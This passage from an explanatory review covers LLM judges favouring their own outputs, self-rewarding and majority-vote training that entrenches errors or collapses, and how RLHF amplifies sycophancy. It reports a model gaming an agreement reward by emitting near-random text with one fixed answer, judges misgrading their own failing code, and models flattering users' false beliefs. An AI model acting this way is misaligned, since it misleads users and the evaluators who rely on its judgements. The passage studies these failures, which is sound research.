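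The assigned identity also influenced practical judgements. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised different models, and security software and medical chatbots built on different models. They favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but that option still came out ahead 65.6% of the time. Telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased" lowered this only to 64.9%.

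Lehr and colleagues take the failure of that instruction as evidence that the models were not merely playing a role. It may only show that such instructions are weak, since prompts to think critically also barely reduced belief entrenchment. Because these experiments are about names, hiding the names should remove much of the effect, but a judge can still favour its own writing when nothing identifies the author.

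### A taste for probable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models give higher ratings to text they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. They measure this with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a perplexity of about 1.18, and less predictable text has a higher perplexity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

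The researchers took conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most of the models they tested favoured the more probable answer more strongly than people did. Except in two weak models, this preference was about as strong whether or not one of the answers was the model's own. If this is right, self-preference is a direct case of self-reinforcing confidence, because a model rates a text highly partly because it gives that text a high probability.

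The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. Both explanations could be true, since a model's own text may be both recognisable and probable.

### When a model is right to prefer itself

The main objection to these findings is that a better model should prefer its own answers. GPT-4's result in the same experiment illustrates this. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues define self-preference as the difference between these rates, 0.520. Despite this large score, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of the pairs, only slightly more often than people did (88%). GPT-4 was usually right to choose its own answer, but it often failed to recognize when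 the other answer was better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference using mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with known answers. Stronger models were better judges and made fewer mistakes, but when their own answer was wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer it anyway. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own. When its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

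Even this doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong is probably a poor judge of any answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, and counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

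The average hides large differences. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no self-preference left on MMLU, while in the Qwen2.5 models it grew with size:

| Qwen2.5 model, on MMLU | Average probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
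| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. This seriously weakens the case that recognizing their own writing caused the models to prefer it on this dataset, although GPT-5, rather than people, judged which summaries were inferior.

The uncorrected figures still matter for feedback loops, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer may approve it regardless of who wrote it. In self-revision the model is judging its own answer, so approving it entrenches the error whether or not the model favours its own work.

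Having the judge reason before it decides does not reliably reduce harmful self-preference. Chen and colleagues found a reduction, but Roytburg and colleagues, who used the stricter control, found inconsistent effects, including increases in Qwen models.

### Newer judges and objective criteria

Other work that controls for quality also finds that self-preference depends on the model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used outside judges to estimate quality and found that writing style and post-training data both influence the bias.

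Models can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether computer code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistakenly mark its own failing code as passing as it was to do so for failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and several Gemma and Qwen models showed no significant self-preference. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it was the most accurate judge, at 97%, and rarely made this mistake with other models' code. The ratio also compares failures on different problems, and GPT-5's code likely failed on problems it misunderstood, which could also lead it to misjudge that code.

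Self-preference can still change a ranking. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges from five model families did. In a separate test of instruction following, using the majority vote of such a panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Benchmarks that models write and grade

A model that writes the test as well as marking it can favour itself in another way. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four less widely used languages, translate all the texts into English, and rank the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average.

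The researchers measured self-bias as the rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two models gave it, so a negative number means self-preference. When the models only wrote the texts and an independent metric scored the translations, self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. When the models also scored the translations, it was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude.

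These figures probably overstate how much each model favours itself, because the other two judges favour themselves too. Suppose three equally good models each ranked themselves first and tied the other two. Each would give itself a rank of 1 and receive an average rank of 2.5 from the others, for a score of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. But a three-way tie would have put each model at rank 2, so each moved itself up by only one place.

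Models' weak command of a language seems to be part of the cause. When writing in Bemba and Aymara, each model used its own repetitive patterns, which it translated better than its rivals did. When the models wrote in English and translated into these languages, the bias was at most 0.15 in either direction. Choosing the most varied texts also reduced the advantage a model gained from writing the test.

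### Reward models and their base models

A reward model is usually trained from a language model, called its base model, and can keep some of that model's preferences. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers had reward models score eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did. This preference remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers trained different base models on the same preference data and still found lasting differences in values.

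The evidence on style is less clear. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) correlated the scores from five reward models with how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, with a maximum of 0.37. All five most favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B, though none was built on it. One built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with its own base's style and 0.17 with that of Llama 3.1 8B. So reward models do respond to particular models' styles, but not necessarily to their own base model's.

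Even a small bias in a reward model can matter once training begins. If two styles are equally common and equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.1 points higher, ideal training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would raise that style's share from 50% to 73%.

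## Training a model to agree with itself

When a model overrates its own answers, the damage lasts longer if those ratings determine what it learns next. In the simplest form of this training, the model answers each question many times, and training reinforces the most common answer without checking it against a correct one. The bias here is factual, meaning a tendency to give a particular wrong answer.

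Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each training question, they sampled 32 chains of reasoning, found the most common final answer, and kept every chain that reached it. One question asked for the total cost of a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. The paper prints three solutions, two of which reach $108. The third reaches $96 because it leaves out the appetizer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on chains like the first two and discarded those like the third.

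Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both figures come from a majority vote over many answers, so training raised accuracy above what voting had achieved before. Scores on three other tests of reading and reasoning rose by 4.4 to 4.8 points.

The method relied on good calibration. On the GSM8K training questions, fewer chains tended to agree on the majority answer when it was wrong, so wrong answers added little noise to the training data. A model that is often confidently wrong would train itself on its mistakes. Some people warned in 2022 that the approach could amplify a model's existing failures, although experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. Voting would do little to correct the confident errors reported in *The Alignment Paradox*, because new samples usually repeated them.

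### Rewards without right answers

Huang and colleagues collected the model's votes once and then trained on them. Later methods use reinforcement learning and take a new vote at every step, so the model's latest answers determine what the next update reinforces. A reward computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities is called an intrinsic reward.

The most common kind is the majority-vote reward. The model produces N answers to a question, and each answer y receives

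r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common final answer among the N, and 0 otherwise

Other intrinsic rewards use the model's token probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these certainty rewards. A different team developed the Martingale Score. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the probability of the token the model chose at position t, and P_t is the set of probabilities it gave to all possible tokens there.

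| Certainty reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | An answer that is likely as a whole |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) × Σ log p_t | Tokens that are likely on average |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) × Σ H(P_t) | Little spread in the next-token probabilities |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) × Σ KL(U ‖ P_t) | Next-token probabilities far from uniform |

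H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability. None of the formulas includes the right answer. They work only to the extent that the model is more often right when it is confident.

### How each update sharpens the answers

As in RLHF, the ideal update under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for the others. If the leading answer has probability p, its new probability p′ is therefore

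p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which is easier to read in terms of odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

In sharpening, each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, while the right answer has 35%. With β = 1, the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor of about 2.72 with each update.

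| | Wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After 1 update | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After 2 updates | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After 3 updates | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer started only five points behind and has almost disappeared, though the model has received no new information about the question. Each update counts the model's own vote as if it came from a new, independent witness who is right 73% of the time.

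If the 40% answer had been right, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 93%, and anyone who samples a single answer would see a large improvement. The formula also applies when there is no right answer. It would turn a 60% lean on a contested political question into 80% after one update and 92% after two. But nearly all the experiments concern mathematics, so it is an open question how strongly this happens with opinions.

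The growth compounds because He and colleagues measure each update from the current model, whereas a KL penalty is usually measured from the original model. In the example, a penalty measured from the original model with β = 1 would hold the wrong answer at 64% however long training continued. But these experiments use much weaker penalties, with β at 0.005 or 0.001, or no penalty at all. At β = 0.005 the multiplier is e^200, so even a penalty measured from the original model would let the majority answer take practically all the probability.

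### What the convergence theorem assumes

He and colleagues prove that under repeated majority-vote training, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, and the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) with each update. As stated in the main text, the theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every update.

A steady rise is not enough. A probability that went from 40% to 45%, then 47.5%, then 48.75%, would rise at every update and never pass 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal one. The probability left for all other answers then does go to zero, and if every update covers exactly that fraction, it eventually shrinks by a factor close to

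1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

This equals the stated e^(−1/β) only if η = 1, meaning that every update reaches the ideal. Even then, the rate holds only in the long run. In the table above, the probability left for other answers falls to 59%, 47% and 41% of its previous value, approaching a limit of 37%. Real updates are much smaller. If each covered 1% of the distance, the factor would be about 0.994, and the remaining probability would take around 110 updates to halve. The theorem reliably predicts the direction of change, but the rate it gives is a best case.

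Whether the other assumption, a stable majority, holds depends on how many answers the model samples. He and colleagues checked it on four problems with 1,024 samples per update, and the leading answer never changed. In one case, an answer that began with under 7% of the votes had 99% after 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used only eight samples. With that many, if the other answers were scattered, the right answer in the 40–35 example would get more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time and tie with it another 16%. With 1,024 samples, it would lead only about 3% of the time. So on a close question, chance in the first few votes may decide which answer training entrenches.

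### Early gains and later collapse

Majority-vote training often works well at first. In *CoRE*, Mehrish (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The method can also help outside mathematics. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions from the web, and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 disciplines, rose from 48.7% to 54.1%. Training with verified answers instead raised it to 56.4%.

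To see what happens later, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without post-training, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on the right answers, and tested both models on problems from American high-school competitions. For a while, majority-vote training matched or beat training on the right answers. Then accuracy fell, while the majority-vote reward kept rising because the model's answers to each problem increasingly agreed with each other.

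The researchers tried to prevent this by varying four settings across the majority-vote reward and the four certainty rewards. Nearly every configuration eventually got worse. When they combined the settings that had stabilised training most, training still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, as expected, since such a penalty does little to restrain the ideal solution.

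Sampling more answers per question made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote more reliably picks the model's most common answer, which isn't necessarily the correct one. A small vote sometimes picks a close runner-up instead, which may be part of why small votes entrench errors more slowly.

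With most of these methods, performance rises and then falls. Self-certainty is a partial exception because it stayed stable for any number of samples, but it also brought little improvement.

How soon collapse happens depends heavily on the model. Under settings chosen to speed it up, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps before fewer than 1% of their intrinsic rewards were correct. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on right answers. Larger models did not always collapse later, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version.

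### Three ways to fail

All these rewards favour confidence, but they go wrong differently. He and colleagues found three patterns:

- Majority-vote and self-certainty rewards degraded gradually.
- The probability reward made answers too short.
- The two entropy rewards made the model repeat itself.

The formulas explain the last two. The earlier two-token answer has a total probability of 0.72 and a geometric mean of about 0.85. If the model adds 20 tokens of repetitive text, each with a probability of 0.99, the total probability falls to 0.59 but the geometric mean rises to 0.98. The probability reward therefore discourages both repetitive text and useful reasoning steps, while the trajectory-level reward, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, encourages padding.

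Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a more extreme failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems. On two, the model matched the best results of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then deteriorated. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

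The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this because it treats each question separately, with the model converging on whichever answer was most likely at the start. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, and giving the same answer to all of them earns the maximum reward because all the samples agree. Learning to do this may be easier than learning to solve hard problems consistently.

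Shafayat and colleagues also tested whether the feedback caused the collapse. They stored majority answers from the original model and trained on those fixed labels instead of taking new votes during training. The labels were no more accurate than the original model's votes, but training became much more stable and performed about as well. Wrong labels alone therefore don't explain the collapse, and the updated model's influence on its own future labels seems to matter a great deal.

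### Averages conceal lost answers

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen problems, for 100 rounds each, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The training changed whether the model's greedy answer was right in only three runs, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model simply became more confident in what it already preferred.

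The outcome depended mainly on how often the highest-reward sample was right. In the two problems that improved, the model's greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward sample was usually right. In the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong.

Sharpening can raise a model's average accuracy while removing right answers. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time on six problems, and 30% of the time on four others where it gives one particular wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 54%. Complete sharpening makes it always right on the six and always wrong on the four. The average rises to 60%, but the model can no longer solve four problems that it sometimes solved before.

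Tan and colleagues got similar results. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the test.

| Training reward | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Right answers | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Self-certainty | 60.4% | 61.5% |
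| The model as judge | 48.3% | 70.6% |

Before training, the model solved nearly nine in ten problems at least once in 16 attempts. After majority-vote training, it solved only six in ten, and further attempts hardly helped. Training on correct answers did not cause this drop, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This comparison is a little unfair because any substantial drop in accuracy counts as a loss, while a gain counts only if accuracy started near zero. Many partly solved problems also became reliably solved, which helps someone who wants one answer.

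The share of problems on which a model got worse varied widely between models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet even the Llama model's average accuracy rose, from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the training would have looked like a success from the average alone.

Lin and colleagues also looked back at the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the right answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the final third, it almost never won. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered. Because the researchers selected problems that ended badly, this decline doesn't mean that right answers usually lose. But it shows that the majority can move from right to wrong during training, contrary to the theorem's assumption. Chance in close votes could cause this,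 and so could training on other problems.

### Gains that sharpening doesn't explain

Majority-vote training can make a model more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which would be impossible if training only moved the model's answers towards its initial majority answer on each problem. He and colleagues tested this on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% by majority vote over 1,024 samples. After majority-vote training on the same problems, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

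Thirty problems is a small test, but sharpening alone doesn't easily explain a 17-point gap. The most likely explanation is that habits reinforced on one problem helped with others. This also fits poorly with the researchers' general conclusion that intrinsic rewards can't take a model beyond its existing knowledge. These rewards may instead spread good reasoning to other problems without distinguishing it from bad reasoning.

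Training on wrong answers can even help. He et al. chose six problems on which the model's highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and trained on each separately. The model became more confident in its mistakes, but its greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two problems were easy to correct, though. Both had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so its preferred samples for them were already mostly right.

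In a larger and more convincing experiment, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, and the model's answers were becoming more unanimous. Even so, its accuracy improved on two separate competition tests.

This may be because some early gains come from the model learning to format its final answer properly, which it can do just as well from wrong answers as from right ones. However, when Tan and colleagues gave random rewards on their arithmetic problems, the model failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

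### Why small datasets avoid collapse

The 32-problem run also avoided the usual collapse. He et al. trained the same model on subsets of DAPO-17k ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set matters because of how rewards are calculated. The training methods in these experiments compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so once all the sampled answers agree, their rewards are equal and the question provides no further training signal. On a small set, the model soon reaches agreement on every question and learning largely stops. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model's answers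 still differ, so training continues to reward any general habit that produces agreement.

Measurements of how far the model moved fit this account. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original was just 0.057. With 512 problems it was about twice that.

This makes intrinsic rewards more practical for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. When He and colleagues trained on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on a separate test. But stable training can still entrench errors on the questions the model has to answer. In the run on 32 wrongly answered problems, the model improved on other questions, while its errors on the training questions became permanent.

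### Measuring the loop

Tan and colleagues propose three measures of what goes wrong when a model sets its own rewards. For each of G sampled answers, let r be the reward used in training and r* the reward it should have received, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The noise is the average error:

noise = (1/G) × Σ |r − r*|

The second measure, coupling, records how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion. If r̃ is the reward the model would have assigned by itself, then

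coupling = 1 − (1/G) × Σ |r − r̃|

For an ordinary majority-vote reward r and r̃ are identical, so coupling is always 1.

The third is skew. Rewarding a wrong answer is an over-reward, and failing to reward a right answer is an under-reward. Skew compares the ratio of the two with what it would be if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often:

skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − (share of right answers / share of wrong answers)

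A negative number means too much over-rewarding.

For example, suppose a model is sampled 20 times on each of two problems. On the first, 18 samples are right, so the majority-vote reward makes no mistakes. On the second, eight samples give the same wrong answer, seven are right and five give scattered wrong answers. The reward goes to the eight instead of the seven, so 15 of the 40 samples are misjudged and noise is about 0.38. The ratio of under-rewards to over-rewards is 7/8, or 0.88, and the ratio of right to wrong answers is 25/15, or 1.67. Skew is the first ratio minus the second, about −0.79.

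Skew must be calculated over a whole set of problems, as it is here. On the second problem alone it would be +0.34, and with a majority-vote reward it can never be negative on a single problem whose majority is wrong. The over-rewarding appears only when the set also includes problems where the majority is right.

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues corrupted the correct rewards for their arithmetic problems in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and, past a certain level, made training collapse. Strong coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. At the same noise level, the model ended up more accurate when most errors were under-rewards than when most were over-rewards.

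Real intrinsic rewards got worse on these measures during training, as noise grew and errors shifted towards over-rewarding. Having the model judge its own answers, instead of counting votes, lowered coupling overall but could leave it high on wrong answers, as one would expect from models that rate their own mistakes as correct. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own judgements of DAPO problems, its average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 25.7% to 13.4%, whereas majority-vote training raised it to 33.0%.

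Lower noise does not guarantee better results. Tan and colleagues also tried a softer reward equal to the share of samples that gave the same answer, so an answer given by 35% of samples receives 0.35 instead of 0. They prove that this reduces the error when the majority is wrong and the right answer is the second most common. But on the six tests, it raised accuracy only to 27.1%. The most common answer still receives the highest reward, so sharpening continues, but more slowly.

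### Why over-rewarding does more harm

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Tan and colleagues ran majority-vote training on the arithmetic problems and used the right answers to correct some of the reward errors as they occurred.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
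| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting fewer than a third of the over-rewards helped slightly more than correcting every under-reward. Part of the reason may be that over-rewards are more common, because as a wrong answer takes over, the model produces fewer right answers that could be under-rewarded. But the earlier experiment held the total noise constant and also found over-rewards more harmful, so their greater number doesn't fully explain the difference.

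The example with a wrong answer at 40% and a right one at 35% helps to show why. If the training corrects only the over-rewards, neither answer is rewarded, so the model learns nothing from this question and the right answer stays at 35%. If training on other questions then improves the model's reasoning, the right answer can win a later vote, and from then on the model is rewarded for giving it.

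If training corrects only the under-rewards, both answers earn 1, and their probabilities rise at the expense of the rest. The ratio between them stays at 40 to 35, so they head towards 53% and 47%, with the wrong answer still ahead. Progress on other questions then has to overcome a wrong answer that training keeps reinforcing. Over-rewards are therefore more harmful than under-rewards, which only waste a chance to learn. For this reason, Tan and colleagues propose pooling rewards from several models, mainly to counter confident mistakes.

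## Training on human approval and the growth of sycophancy

RLHF uses human judgement, which majority-vote training lacks. But people often prefer answers that agree with them, and training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit in the model. The result is sycophancy, or agreeing with or approving of the user more than the facts or merits justify. This often strengthens the user's own belief, because the model's agreement looks like independent support.

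### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours and test them in different ways:

- In factual agreement, the model accepts a mistake the user has made. A typical test adds "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to a question, where X is wrong.
- In giving way under pressure, the model drops its answer because the user objects, even though the objection contains no argument. The usual test is some version of "Are you sure?"
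- In social approval, the model endorses what the user has done or plans to do, or praises the user's character.

A reply can contradict what a user says and still be sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." Because the reply contradicts the user, it would count in the model's favor on a test of factual agreement, but it probably tells the user what they hoped to hear.

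Most of the theory is about factual agreement, while the largest experiments on users study social approval, so evidence about one is only suggestive about the other.

### From people's choices to a biased reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed the data used to train reward models. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

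Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such a bias first enters the reward model, and that optimisation then amplifies it.

Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either group. For each such pair, let P be the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is the average of the log-odds over all these pairs:

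B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

A standard reward model also treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If people's preferences fit that form, a reward model with enough data reproduces them exactly. B is then the average amount by which agreeing answers outscore correcting ones, so agreeing answers earn more reward on average if and only if B is above zero. If people prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, it scores about half a point higher.

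B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because a few errors that people reject decisively can outweigh many that they mildly like. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the error is blatant. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

Real preferences won't fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the average lead is then at least

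B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and δ is a limit such that every real and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With B = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points still guarantees a lead of 0.28. An error of five points guarantees nothing, although the lead may well exist anyway.

This bias differs from a political lean in the data. B can be positive both for a user who thinks taxes are too high and for one who thinks they are too low, because in each case raters like the answer that agrees with the user. A dataset that covers both sides equally would still teach the reward model to score agreement higher.

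Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief in the prompt. Raters may share the belief, or they may find agreement kinder even if they don't. The researchers conjecture that the bias will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person certainly holds the belief. They have not tested this, but it matters in practice because a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own message.

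### How optimisation enlarges the bias

Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. As with the majority-vote reward, the ideal update multiplies the odds, here by e^(0.5/β):

new odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × e^(0.5/β)

The share of agreeing answers rises to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 0.25. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in their formulas means stronger optimisation. The share also depends on how often the model initially agreed.

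| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

A 62% preference among raters can thus produce a model that agrees with the mistake nearly all the time. Agreement can also grow over several rounds of training. If each new version starts from the previous one and trains on a reward with the same bias, four rounds at β = 1 raise agreement from 30% to 41%, 54%, 66% and then 76%, the same final rate as one round at β = 0.25.

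Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. Then

new average of g − old average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/β), and the covariance and Z both refer to the reference model's answers. Training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(r/β). When g can only be 1 or 0, this becomes

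change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with β = 1, if corrections earn zero, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.19, or about 11 points.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost never agrees with the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the truth effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds for moderate optimisation, but the last row of the table shows that at β = 0.1, even a model that initially agreed 1% of the time ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

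When optimisation is weak (large β), the direction of change depends only on average rewards. If the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over the prompts, is positive, agreement rises for every β above some threshold. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3 because it is especially charming. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, less than corrections, and with β = 10 their share falls slightly, from 30% to 29.7%. With β = 1 it rises to 43%, and with β = 0.25 it exceeds 99%. A developer who looked only at average scores would conclude that training on this reward model would reduce sycophancy.

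The same thing can happen without further training, when software samples N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. The change in agreement is then

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, only answers near the top of the reward scale count. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the best of just four samples would agree with the user 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time.

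These results assume unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the ideal solution. Like the convergence theorem for majority votes, they therefore predict the direction of change more reliably than its size.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the error and 64 correcting it. Public reward models then scored all 128 answers.

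The reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts and favoured corrections on the rest. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N samples, increasing N increased agreement on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. They had used a different model's answers to measure which response the reward model favoured on each prompt, so that preference seems to depend partly on the prompt and the reward model.

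They also found that a model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before. This can happen even if most prompts favour correction, because a model has little room to improve on questions it already answers correctly, so a minority of prompts on which it is unsure can dominate the overall effect of training. One weakness of the scoring test is that the answers were written under explicit instructions to agree or correct, and a model without those instructions might write less blatant ones.

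*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of flattery more carefully, using 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each question to flatter the user, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery. Both answers had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in flattery. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

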